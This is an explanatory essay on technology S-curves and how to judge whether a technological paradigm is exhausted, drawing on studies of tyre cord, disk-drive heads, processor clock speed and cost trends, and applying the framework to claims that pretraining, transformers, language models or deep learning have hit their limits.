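# Technology S-curves and how to judge whether a technological paradigm is near exhaustion

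## What a technology S-curve is and what it means for a technology to be exhausted

A technology S-curve is a graph of a technology's performance against the effort put into improving it. Early effort improves performance only a little, later effort improves it much more, and eventually each further unit of effort improves it less and less, so the curve looks like a stretched S. Richard Foster, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, popularized the idea among business readers in his book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986).

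Managers and investors use the S-curve mostly when a technology that used to improve reliably has slowed down and they have to judge whether it is exhausted or only delayed. A firm that gives up on the technology too early misses years of further improvement, while one that wrongly persists keeps paying for research that cannot succeed as a rival builds the replacement.

One rule of thumb, from SKMurphy's *Chalk Talk* (2022), uses a team's own record to place a technology on the curve. If most attempts fail but one occasionally produces a jump, the team is on the flat early part. If the team can routinely predict which efforts will succeed, it is somewhere in the middle. If progress was reliable and has slowed considerably despite continued investment, the technology is probably hitting its limits. The condition about investment keeps managers from mistaking the effects of a budget cut for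 a limit. But a material shortage or a bad design choice can slow progress even when spending is steady, and the rule can't distinguish these from a real limit.

### Foster's model

The vertical axis of Foster's graph shows whatever aspect of performance customers pay for, such as strength, speed or reliability. The horizontal axis shows cumulative effort, the total money or working hours spent since work began. The curve flattens towards a ceiling, a level of performance that the technology does not pass. Sailing ships, for instance, could draw no more power than the wind supplied.

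*Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) explains the S-shape by what researchers do at each stage. At first they explore, learning a lot about dead ends but improving measured performance very little. Then they exploit what they have learned, and the same spending yields much larger gains. Returns fall as they gradually use up the improvements that this knowledge made possible.

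Foster illustrated the model with tyre cord, the fabric that reinforces a rubber tyre. Manufacturers moved from cotton to rayon, then to nylon and polyester. Cotton weakens as it heats, and TIME reported when the first rayon-cord passenger tyres went on sale that the inside of a tyre at 50 or 60 miles an hour often reached 220°F. At 200°F, rayon had about 45% more tensile strength than cotton. The makers claimed that four layers of rayon were as sturdy as six of cotton, which implies a similar advantage of 50% per layer.

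In Foster's model, a successor usually performs worse at first than the technology it will replace and overtakes it later. Early tyres made with nylon cord, for example, thumped after standing for a while, and drivers thought something was wrong with the car. According to TIME's *Rescue for Rayon*, every carmaker still chose rayon for that reason, but nylon was slowly gaining in the tyre market and the eight American rayon producers did not expect to hold it off forever. Polyester came later still, and *Polyester fiber*, a survey of the material's history, lists tyre cord among its relatively new and fast-growing uses.

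Many successors fail, however. In *Built for Destruction*, a 2008 interview in Consulting Magazine, Foster discussed a hypothetical hundred attackers, of which established firms crush the first 35. His example was EMI, which made the first CAT scanner but could not afford to keep pace with development.

The tyre-cord story is good evidence that one material displaced another, but weaker evidence that the earlier material had run out of improvements, since a better rival can displace a technology that is still improving. Showing that a technology is exhausted requires comparing its gains with the research effort that produced them.

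In *Technology Dynamics*, a lecture for business students at MIT, Murray (2008) describes the production of phthalic anhydride, an ingredient of soft plastics, from naphthalene. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other firms spent about 100 man-years looking for more efficient processes, and performance improved steadily. Between 1958 and 1972 they spent another 70 man-years but made only limited progress, and eventually progress stopped.

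Research effort averaged 5.6 man-years per calendar year in the first period and 5.0 in the second. This drop is too small for a loss of funding to explain the slowdown, but the chemistry can explain it. A molecule of naphthalene has ten carbon atoms and a molecule of phthalic anhydride has eight, so two are lost. Even a perfect process gets only about 1.2 pounds of product from a pound of naphthalene (the added weight is oxygen). The rival raw material, orthoxylene, already has eight carbon atoms, and a pound of it can yield at most about 1.4 pounds. Murray puts that advantage at 20%. The rounded figures give 17%, but the exact molecular weights give 21%, which is close to Murray's figure.

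Even here, the ceiling did not determine when the switch happened. Orthoxylene was the more expensive material until the early 1960s, when advances in oil refining made it plentiful, and it caught up only then.

Few technologies have a ceiling that can be found by counting atoms, which limits the model's use for prediction. Foster was optimistic and called his fourth chapter "The S-curve: A new forecasting tool", according to the reading list in MIT's *The Evolution of Markets and Patterns of Technology*. Murray, teaching the same model about two decades later, warned students that it is "not a magic forecasting tool" and recommended using it to start a discussion and bring out assumptions.

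### The logistic function

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here P is performance and t is effort (or time, if the horizontal axis shows time). Of the three parameters, K is the ceiling, the growth rate r sets how quickly the curve climbs, and the midpoint t0 is the effort at which performance reaches half the ceiling. The constant e is about 2.718.

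Suppose a hypothetical technology has a ceiling of 100 points, a growth rate of 0.05 per million dollars and a midpoint at $100 million. After $80 million of research, the exponent is −0.05 × (80 − 100) = 1, e^1 is 2.718, and performance is 100 / (1 + 2.718), or 26.9 points. After $120 million, the exponent is −1, e^(−1) is 0.368, and performance is 100 / (1 + 0.368), or 73.1 points. The following table shows the results at other levels of spending.

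| Cumulative effort ($ million) | Performance (points) | Gain from the last $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 60 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| 80 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 23.1 |
| 120 | 73.1 | 23.1 |
| 140 | 88.1 | 15.0 |
| 160 | 95.3 | 7.2 |
| 180 | 98.2 | 2.9 |

The largest gains lie on either side of the midpoint, and a little algebra shows why. The slope of a logistic curve at any point is rP(1 − P/K). The factor P grows as the technology improves, while the factor (1 − P/K), the share of the ceiling still unclaimed, shrinks. Rearranging the expression gives

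slope = rK/4 − (r/K)(P − K/2)²

The squared term can only reduce the slope, and it is zero when P equals K/2. So absolute growth is fastest at half the ceiling, the inflection point, where the slope is rK/4. For the invented technology, that slope is 1.25 points per million dollars.

The percentage growth rate, which is the slope divided by P, equals r(1 − P/K). It falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point. Anyone who tracks a technology by its yearly percentage improvement will therefore see a slowdown long before the absolute gains start to shrink, and may declare the technology exhausted before its years of largest gains. The formula is also only a convenient description that real technologies need not follow, and fitting it to early data may give a very poor estimate of K.

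### Effort, time and adoption

Foster's curve plots progress against effort, but most published charts plot it against time, which can look quite different. Suppose the developers of the hypothetical technology stop all research for five years after spending their first $100 million. A chart against time would show five flat years. The pause would not appear on a chart against effort, where the technology would stay at the $100 million point, at which the next dollar improves it most.

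Growing budgets create the opposite illusion by hiding diminishing returns. Suppose performance starts at 50 points and the developers spend $12 million in the first year, $15 million in the second and $31 million in the third. Performance rises to about 65, then 80, then 95 points. Plotted against time, this is a straight line, even though only five points remain below the ceiling and the third year's gain cost about two and a half times as much as the first year's.

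An adoption curve instead shows the share of potential users who have taken up a product by a given date. In Smart Business' *The S-Curve*, a columnist who had advised the tyre maker Firestone in 1979 recalls that radial tyres, a newer design, took seven years to reach 10% of the market and seven more to reach 90%. These figures fit a logistic curve, on which going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/r years, where r is the annual growth rate. That makes r about 0.63 per year and puts the midpoint ten and a half years after launch. The implied share at launch is 0.14%, which is believable for a new product.

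Adoption has a known ceiling, because no product can win more than 100% of its market, but performance has no such obvious maximum. The two can also change independently. Sales of radial tyres could have followed the same path even if the tyres had not improved at all. A flattening adoption curve means that a product is running out of new customers, which is no evidence that engineers can't improve it further.

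### Paradigm, plateau, exhaustion and temporary slowdown

In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving selected technical problems, based on selected scientific principles and materials. Engineers share this pattern and make successive improvements within it. Making phthalic anhydride from naphthalene is a small paradigm by this definition. Improving that process is progress within the paradigm, but using orthoxylene as the raw material instead falls outside it.

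A plateau is a stretch in which the chosen measure of performance hardly rises, whatever the cause. To refute a claimed plateau, one has to show that the measure did rise, or that it had stopped registering improvements that other measures of the same performance picked up.

A technological paradigm is exhausted when further effort within it, however great, would improve performance only a little. Calling a paradigm exhausted is therefore partly a prediction, which is false if a team working within the paradigm later achieves a large improvement, even at great expense. Anyone making the claim should state beforehand a numerical threshold for what counts as large.

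A slowdown is temporary if engineers can remove its cause without leaving the paradigm. The claim that a slowdown is temporary is false if progress stays slow after engineers remove the supposed cause and keep up their effort, or if they can remove the cause only by adopting a different paradigm.

People who disagree about whether a slowdown is temporary or a sign of exhaustion can easily avoid being proved wrong. Those who think it is temporary can name a new cause each time progress fails to recover, while those who think the paradigm is exhausted can attribute any recovery to a new paradigm. To be testable, a claim of temporary slowdown needs a named cause and a date by which progress should resume, and a claim of exhaustion needs a definition of what counts as part of the paradigm, set before the results come in.

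Gans and colleagues argue that if the shape of the curve depends on when people choose to explore and when to exploit, a plateau may reflect those choices more than the technology. They compare two electric-car companies that relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built its business around existing batteries and planned stations where drivers could swap empty batteries for charged ones. Tesla began with a luxury car whose buyers cared less about price, and kept developing the technology. Better Place sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013, after investors had put in more than $1 billion. Between 2010 and 2018, lithium-ion battery costs fell by 90%.

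One firm's plateau is poor evidence that a technology is exhausted. An observer who had watched only Better Place could easily have written off the battery-powered car. Gans and colleagues conclude that strategy, not fundamental physical limits, constrains long-term performance. That is too strong as a general claim, since no strategy could have produced 1.4 pounds of phthalic anhydride from a pound of naphthalene.

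Exhaustion is also different from replacement. A better rival can replace a technology that still has room to improve, and an exhausted technology can stay in use for decades if nothing better comes along. Foster advised switching early. In *Innovation*, a review of Foster's book, Peters (1986) described its central idea as being that big companies must be "close to ruthless in cannibalizing their current products" just when those products earn the most.

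### The same ideas in artificial intelligence

The paradigm at issue in current arguments about AI is deep learning. Engineers build a neural network, a program with many layers of simple calculating units, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit many examples. Effort is commonly measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but it can also be measured by money or researchers' time.

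During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one word or piece of a word at a time. Pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the model's average error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. For each word or piece, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the loss to 0.69. Since nobody can predict text perfectly, loss falls towards a floor above zero, whereas Foster's curve rises towards a ceiling.

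In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts questions or tasks and receives a reward when it does well. Developers then measure the model's abilities using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark's maximum score, usually 100%, is set by the test, so scores that level off just below it are not evidence that the technology has reached its limit.

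These terms help distinguish claims that sound alike. "Pretraining has stalled" is about one stage of training, and it could be true while reinforcement learning continues to produce better models. "Deep learning is exhausted" is a much stronger claim, because it rules out further large gains from any stage of neural network training, no matter how much effort developers put in.

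## How often real technologies follow an S-curve

Many technologies do not follow a single smooth S-curve, though some do level off as Foster described. In larger samples, unit costs often fall at a fairly steady percentage rate for decades, and performance often stays flat for years and then jumps. A flat stretch alone is therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its ceiling.

### Flat stretches and jumps

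In *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004), Sood and Tellis used product performance data on 23 technologies to examine whether the S-curve was a law or a self-fulfilling prophecy. They then published a journal article, *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), on 14 technologies in four markets. They measured each technology by the property that mattered most to buyers, such as a lamp's light output per watt, and tracked the best performance among products on sale.

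The typical record looked like a staircase, with long flat stretches and sharp jumps. Sood and Tellis also found that the paths of rival technologies could cross several times or never, whereas Foster's model implies one decisive overtaking.

When one technology overtakes another, the change in lead can be a misleading sign of which will win. As Sood, James and colleagues (2012) recount in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, liquid-crystal computer monitors first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, but the tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Sony had kept investing in tubes, and in 2006 it had to seek a joint venture with Samsung to make liquid-crystal monitors.

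Flat stretches cause the same problem, because a technology's record in the middle of one looks just like the top of an S-curve until performance jumps again.

Some of the flatness comes from the way the researchers measured performance. The best product on sale stays the same until a firm launches a better one, even if laboratories make progress every month. This could easily explain a flat year or two, but it is unlikely to explain the ten- or twenty-year gaps in some of the records.

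Normal pauses between improvements vary enormously in length. Sood and colleagues estimated the typical wait between improvements and the typical size of an improvement for each of 25 technologies. The table shows six of these technologies, with the sizes converted from logarithms into multiples of the previous performance.

| Technology | Measure | Typical wait (years) | Typical jump |
|---|---|---|---|
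| Incandescent lamps | Light per watt | 19.7 | × 1.12 |
| Optical memory | Bytes per square inch | 10.8 | × 3.6 |
| Galvanic-cell batteries | Energy per kilogram | 5.7 | × 1.40 |
| Liquid-crystal displays | Pixels per square inch | 3.3 | × 1.65 |
| Fibre optics | Megabits per second | 1.9 | × 8.9 |
| Magnetic memory | Bytes per square inch | 1.3 | × 1.42 |

Five years without progress would therefore be unremarkable for optical memory, but about four times the normal wait for magnetic memory. It makes sense to compare a pause with earlier ones in the same technology before drawing conclusions from it.

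### A forecasting test on 25 technologies

A curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly, so Sood and colleagues also tested the S-curve on years they had not used to fit the models. They collected 804 technology-years of data (one technology-year is one year's record for one technology) from six markets: lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. They forecast the last five years, 2005 to 2009, from the earlier data.

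Their own model, which they named Step and Wait, treats progress as a series of jumps separated by flat periods. It estimates the next wait by combining the technology's own history with the histories of other technologies. Leaving out outside influences, the formula is

expected next wait = k(b + T1 + … + Tn) / (kn + a − 1)

where T1 to Tn are the waits so far and k, a and b are constants estimated from the other technologies. Suppose that k is 1, a is 3 and b is 8. A brand-new technology, with no waits on record, has an expected first wait of 8/2, or 4 years. If it then goes through three waits of 10 years each, the expected next wait rises to (8 + 30)/5, or 7.6 years. As the record grows, the technology's own average counts for more and the general average for less. A similar formula gives the size of the next jump.

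The competing models included an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year, and three formulas that produce S-curves: the logistic function; the Gompertz curve, which has an earlier inflection point; and the Bass model, which marketing researchers devised to describe how customers adopt a new product. Another was a deliberately naive forecast that performance would not change.

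Step and Wait is fitted to data from all the technologies at once, whereas analysts normally fit an S-curve to one technology at a time. To make the comparison fair, Sood and colleagues also pooled information across technologies for the exponential and S-shaped models. They started every forecast from the last known data point. In a second round, they added five more facts about each technology to the models, including its year of introduction and the number of technologies competing with it.

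The table shows the median error as a factor. A value of 1.22 means the forecast was typically too high or too low by about 22%.

| Forecast | Median error, past performance only | Median error, with the five further facts |
|---|---|---|
| Step and Wait | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| No change | 1.27 | not applicable |
| Logistic | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| Bass | 1.32 | 1.75 |
| Gompertz | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Exponential | 1.57 | 1.35 |

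Using only past performance, all three S-curves did worse than a forecast of no change. In the second round, Step and Wait was the most accurate model, or tied for it, on 10 of the 25 technologies, and the logistic function on 5. The logistic function did better on the cathode-ray tube, for example, with an error of about 1% compared with about 14% for Step and Wait.

Step and Wait's lead is less impressive because five of its ten wins had an error of 0.00. A model is very unlikely to predict the date and size of a jump that precisely, so these five technologies almost certainly stayed at the same performance throughout the test, as the model predicted. It did badly on some of the technologies that changed, and its forecasts for light-emitting diodes and laser printers were off by a factor of about four. The model is useful for showing that periods without change are normal, but it is a poor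 guide to when they will end.

The five technologies that stayed flat were arc lamps, optical memory, copper and aluminium cables, and two kinds of battery. The typical wait between jumps was longer than five years for each, so by that measure none had been flat for unusually long by the end of the test. Some may still have been exhausted, but Step and Wait cannot identify an exhausted technology because it has no ceiling and always predicts another jump eventually.

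Sood and colleagues found that technologies with many past improvements had shorter waits before the next one, and that the link between the number of past improvements and the size of the next jump was too weak to distinguish from chance. If technologies generally wore out, those with many past improvements should have had longer waits and smaller jumps. This is only modest evidence against a general tendency to wear out, because fast-moving technologies accumulate more improvements, which could hide a slowdown within each technology.

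### Disk-drive heads

The Harvard researcher Clayton Christensen studied what happens when firms believe a component is near its limit. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), the first of two papers on disk drives, covers components such as the head, the part that reads and writes data. Early heads had a core of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. Engineers expected that they would soon be unable to make ferrite heads any smaller or more precise, and firms began developing thin-film heads, made from very thin layers of metal.

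IBM was selling drives with thin-film heads by 1979. Fujitsu and Hitachi stayed with ferrite heads for much longer and reached far higher recording densities with them than IBM had before switching. They too eventually switched, so the engineers were right that ferrite had a limit, but they thought it was closer than it was.

Christensen concluded that progress flattened at individual firms rather than across the whole industry. Sometimes a firm's progress stopped because its managers had forecast that the technology was maturing and moved their engineers elsewhere, which made the forecast look correct in the firm's own records. Firms that switched early gained no strategic advantage over firms that kept improving the old component.

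This is direct evidence that believing a technology is exhausted can cause its progress to plateau, but it comes from a single industry in which several capable firms happened to make different choices. If they had all abandoned ferrite at the same time, nobody would have learned how much more it could improve.

### Steadily falling costs in 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found much smoother progress when they looked at cost. They gathered inflation-adjusted unit costs for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They repeatedly picked a past date, fitted a formula to the data available by then, and compared its forecasts with later costs.

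Two simple formulas did well. The first, a generalized form of Moore's law, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, m is the rate of decline and B is a constant. The second is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. It ties cost to x, the total number of units made so far:

cost = C × x^(−w)

The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as accurate because total production tended to grow exponentially. If costs fall at rate m and total production grows at rate g, the two laws describe the same path, with Wright's exponent w equal to m/g. For example, if costs fall by 10% a year and total production grows by 25% a year, both at continuous rates, then w is 0.4 and each doubling of production multiplies cost by 2^(−0.4),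 or 0.76. Total production doubles in 2.8 years, and a 10% annual decline over that time also multiplies cost by 0.76.

When Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of solar electricity, it had recently risen, partly because materials had become more expensive. Industry experts expected the rise to be brief, and the forecast extended the long-term trend despite it. Electricity from home systems was projected to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Solar costs did fall steeply in the following decade. The forecast is much less certain for the later date, as the top of the range is 4 times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times for 2030.

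These results don't disprove the S-curve, since Nagy and colleagues tested no S-shaped formula. Their data series were also short, from 10 to 39 years, and annual production rarely fell much in any of them, so the sample contains few technologies in decline. Cost can also keep falling after performance stops improving. Beer was among the easiest products to forecast, and if a brewery makes the same beer more cheaply every year, a performance curve won't show that progress.

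Measuring cost may also explain why the exponential curve did well here and badly in the test on 25 technologies. An industry's average cost reflects many small improvements by many producers, whereas the best product on sale changes only when a firm launches something better.

### How well the S-curve can be defended

A fair objection to the study by Sood and colleagues is that a sample with more old technologies might contain more finished S-curves. Four of the six markets they studied were in computing and communications, and some of the technologies were very young. One type of display entered the market in 2004, which left almost no history before the test began in 2005, so no method could have found its ceiling.

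But the objection applies at least as strongly to the evidence in favour. Foster's examples range from artificial hearts to tyre cord, but they illustrate a theory and are not a systematic sample. Sood and colleagues chose their markets for variety and long records, and reported both the technologies that fitted the logistic function and those that did not. Their sample is the better guide to how common S-curves are, at least in electronics, lighting and batteries.

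A somewhat better defence of the S-curve is that a technology's progress can look different depending on what is measured. Makers of cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on resolution until liquid-crystal displays offered buyers a thinner screen. Once buyers care about something new, engineers may work on that instead, and the old measure can flatten while the product as a whole improves. A different measure might therefore turn some of the staircases into smoother curves. But it could equally turn an apparent S-curve into steady progress, so this defence makes every plateau on a single measure less convincing as evidence of exhaustion, including the ones that seem to support Foster.

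Foster would reply that these studies should have plotted performance against effort. Sood and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on research spending. Twenty years without improvement in lamp efficiency could simply mean that few people were working on it. Gans and colleagues credit Foster with making a successful forecast this way. He saw how improvement per unit of effort was changing in memory chips and predicted that competitive advantage would move from chipmakers to software firms.

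The data on 25 technologies neither confirm nor refute this reply. Resources may matter, because when more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller jumps and after longer waits, as one would expect if they shared a limited pool of money and researchers. But plotting progress against effort would remove a flat stretch only if work had slowed during it. If a laboratory spent the same amount every year and made no progress until the tenth, the curve would have the same shape whether plotted against time or effort.

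Another defence is the argument that firms' choices shape the curve, which Gans and colleagues back with a mathematical model. In it, a founder decides how many years, T, to explore before selling anything. Performance is zero until then and afterwards jumps to a ceiling, which they assume is equal to T. The founder picks the T that maximizes

profit(T) / (1 + d)^T − cost(T)

where d is the rate at which the founder discounts future profit. Suppose, for illustration, that profit equals the square of performance and exploration is free. The best T is then 2/ln(1 + d). A patient founder with a discount rate of 10% explores for 21 years and reaches a performance of 21, while an impatient one with a rate of 20% stops after 11 years and reaches 11. An outsider would see the same technology level off at two different heights.

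The model shows how impatience could create a low plateau, but this result depends on the assumption that longer exploration always raises the ceiling. The model has no physical maximum, so it cannot show that strategy matters more than physics. It also assumes an S-shape and simplifies it to a single step, which happens to resemble the staircases that Sood and Tellis found.

An experiment by Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso, which Gans and colleagues describe, supports the idea better. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could try different locations, recipes and prices. Among those paid according to their profit throughout the experiment, 40% found the best location. Among those paid only for profit in the second half, who were therefore free to fail early, 80% found it. Both groups had the same opportunity, so the difference came from the incentives.

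However, longer exploration does not always win commercially. In the 1970s race to make human insulin, the Biogen team chose the more exploratory route of copying human genetic material. Genentech built the DNA from commercially available ingredients, which was less interesting scientifically, and made human insulin first.

Gans and colleagues argue that a whole industry follows one S-curve only if its firms see the same opportunity, have access to the same technology and learn from one another's failures. When these conditions hold, it matters less if one firm gives up early, because others can continue from where it stopped, as Fujitsu and Hitachi did with ferrite heads. A plateau is more convincing evidence of a limit when several well-funded firms have kept working on the problem independently and all have stalled.

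## Fixing which technology is being judged

When every firm in an industry has stalled, they may well have reached a limit, but only of what they were all trying to improve. Ferrite heads were exhausted, but disk drives kept improving after their makers eventually gave up on those heads. A claim that "the technology" is exhausted is therefore neither true nor false until the person making it names the technology.

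The technology being judged usually belongs to one of four levels. A component is a part that engineers can replace while keeping the rest of the product, such as the head in a disk drive. A method is a way of getting more performance, such as running a processor faster. A product design is the way the components fit together. A paradigm, in Dosi's sense, is the broad pattern within which engineers choose components, methods and designs.

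### The envelope curve

An envelope curve is the overall path of a succession of overlapping S-curves. Suppose three generations of a hypothetical technology have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 points, and reach their midpoints in years 5, 10 and 15. Each follows a logistic function with a growth rate of 1 per year, so their sum is

total(t) = 10 / (1 + e^(−(t − 5))) + 100 / (1 + e^(−(t − 10))) + 1,000 / (1 + e^(−(t − 15)))

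In year 10, for example, the first generation contributes 10 / (1 + e^(−5)), or 9.9 points. The second is at half its ceiling and contributes 50, and the third contributes 1,000 / (1 + e^5), or 6.7.

| Year | First generation | Second generation | Third generation | Total | Growth of total in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 93% |
| 6 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 62% |
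| 7 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 13.9 | 50% |
| 8 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 22.4 | 61% |
| 9 | 9.8 | 26.9 | 2.5 | 39.2 | 75% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 50.0 | 6.7 | 66.6 | 70% |
| 11 | 10.0 | 73.1 | 18.0 | 101.1 | 52% |
| 12 | 10.0 | 88.1 | 47.4 | 145.5 | 44% |
| 13 | 10.0 | 95.3 | 119.2 | 224.5 | 54% |
| 14 | 10.0 | 98.2 | 268.9 | 377.1 | 68% |
| 15 | 10.0 | 99.3 | 500.0 | 609.3 | 62% |
| 16 | 10.0 | 99.8 | 731.1 | 840.8 | 38% |
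| 17 | 10.0 | 99.9 | 880.8 | 990.7 | 18% |
| 18 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 952.6 | 1,062.5 | 7% |
| 19 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 982.0 | 1,092.0 | 3% |

By year 9 the first generation has reached 98% of its ceiling, yet the total grows by 75% that year. Between years 5 and 15 the total rises 107-fold, although two of the three generations have almost stopped growing by year 15. Its annual growth dips to 44% in year 12, when the second generation is flattening and the third is still small. Someone watching only the total could easily mistake that dip for a sign that the whole paradigm is near exhaustion.

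The real end begins around year 16, because there is no fourth generation. The earlier rows show no sign of this. A long record of growth in an envelope curve shows that engineers have found successors before, which is some reason to expect another but no guarantee.

Adding the columns makes sense when the generations work side by side. If each generation replaces the last, the envelope is the largest figure in each row. This envelope also keeps rising, but less smoothly, and its growth slows to about 20% in years 7 and 12, just before a successor takes the lead.

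### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs through per second, and for decades it was the figure by which many buyers judged a computer. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains why it stopped rising. The power a chip consumes is proportional to

clock speed × (supply voltage)²

As engineers shrank transistors, they also lowered the voltage. Power use is roughly proportional to clock speed times the square of the voltage, so a 30% voltage cut lets the clock speed roughly double without using more power. By 2004 further cuts were becoming infeasible because they required transistors that switch on more easily, and such transistors leak current when they are off. At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock speed doubles the power, and chips were already producing about as much heat as a mass-market computer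 could get rid of. Clock speed had been growing about 100-fold per decade, but the National Research Council put growth after 2004, including its forecast to 2020, at about twofold per decade.

According to Berkeley Lab, the chip industry's roadmap in 2005 still projected processors running well above 20 GHz by 2013, but actual chips stayed at around 3 GHz.

Other measures of the same chips kept improving. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues compiled data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers and found that transistor counts had risen 16,000-fold in the 25 years after Intel released its 80386. Even the logic gates, the small circuits that make up a processor, kept getting faster after clock speeds stagnated.

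The gates could improve without clock speeds rising because designers had also been raising clock speeds by splitting the processing of each instruction into more and shorter steps, from two in the 80386 to more than 30 in one version of the Pentium 4. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that without this and other design changes, processors would have been running at only about 500 MHz. But short steps waste energy, and once power became the main constraint, designers went back to doing more work in each step while the gates were still improving.

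Chipmakers spent the extra transistors on more cores, processing units that work in parallel. In *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, Rupp found that transistor counts were still growing exponentially when AMD's Epyc server processors reached 19 billion. Nvidia's Rubin, a graphics processor for AI, has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). It performs up to 50 million billion low-precision operations per second, compared with 10 million billion for the previous generation.

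Parallel performance cannot fully replace clock speed, however. If a tenth of a program's work has to run in sequence, even unlimited cores can make it at most ten times faster. For the owner of such a program, the limit on clock speed was the one that mattered. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues also warned in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011) that the voltage problem might soon restrict the number of useful cores. Rubin's performance does not refute this for general-purpose processors, because neural-network arithmetic is unusually easy to divide among many units.

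### New designs from existing components

A product can also change greatly while its components stay the same. Henderson and Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) defines architectural innovations as those that "change the architecture of a product without changing its components", where the architecture is the way the components fit together. Henderson and Clark found that seemingly minor changes of this kind had sometimes been disastrous for established firms.

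In 1980, for example, Seagate shrank the existing "Winchester" type of hard drive to the size of a 5.25-inch floppy drive so that it would fit inside a desktop computer. According to *1980*, the Computer History Museum's entry on this drive, Tandon shipped a competing model the same year and ten more manufacturers followed in 1981.

Christensen's first paper found that firms gained no strategic advantage by switching early to a new component. His second, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), reports that newcomers did have an advantage in architectural innovation. A manager at an established firm could therefore have judged correctly how much every component could still improve and yet have lost the market. On a graph of storage capacity, the small drive would have looked like a step backwards, since it held less than the larger drives of the time and the graph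 did not show its advantage in size.

### Four claims about AI

Common claims about the limits of AI fall on different levels, and some are not claims of exhaustion at all.

The claim "pretraining is finished" is about a method. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made a version of it at the NeurIPS conference on 13 December 2024. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, as reported in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to supply the text, a passage quoted at more length in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. The phrase "as we know it" doesn't specify how much pretraining must change to count as a new method. If pretraining on text written by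 other models produced large gains, Sutskever could call it a new method and a critic could call it the old one.

"Language models are a dead end" is a claim about a product design. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) attributes this view to LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who spoke there on 1 April 2026. The phrase is the university's summary, but LeCun himself called the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His claim is about where the design can lead, so language models could improve for another decade without refuting it. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other kinds of data to predict the results of their actions. These could still be neural networks, so his view does not imply that deep learning is finished.

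The claim that transformers are finished is about a component. A transformer is a type of neural network in which each piece of the input can draw directly on the others. AI researchers call it an architecture, but it functions as a component of a language model, since developers could replace it with another network and keep the data and training methods. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has perhaps come closest to saying that transformers are finished. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview of 26 September 2025, Patel asked him whether language models are a dead end, and they also discussed how poorly current architectures cope with situations unlike their training.

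That is a complaint about a weakness, and a technology with a weakness may still have years of improvement left. Sutton's proposed remedy also keeps neural networks. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he argues that a modified training algorithm can fix catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills as it learns new ones.

The claim "deep learning is finished" is about the whole paradigm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus came close to making it in March 2022, when he argued that deep learning was hitting a wall and that progress required combining it with programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

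The table lists observations that would bear on each claim, whatever its record so far.

| Claim | Level | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers are finished | Component | Transformers stop improving while another network, with the same data and compute, does not | A transformer makes a large gain over earlier ones |
| Pretraining is finished | Method | Much more pretraining barely improves a model that then gets the same later training | More pretraining produces a large gain with the later training unchanged |
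| Language models are a dead end | Product design | They keep failing at tasks in the physical world that systems trained on video learn to do | A language model matches people on an agreed range of tasks, including physical ones |
| Deep learning is finished | Paradigm | Well-funded teams stall with every kind of neural network training | Any kind of neural network training produces a large gain |

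A large gain from pretraining would show that deep learning is not exhausted, but a stall would not show the opposite, because other deep learning methods might still be improving. Even if all of them had stalled, researchers might invent a new one, like the fourth generation missing from the envelope example.

### Whether reinforcement learning starts a new curve

Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains models to work through problems at length, is the hardest case to classify. It has its own kind of effort and its own raw material, problems with checkable answers, but it normally starts from a pretrained model and adjusts the same network. Some analysts model AI progress as the sum of two S-curves, with reasoning as a new curve.

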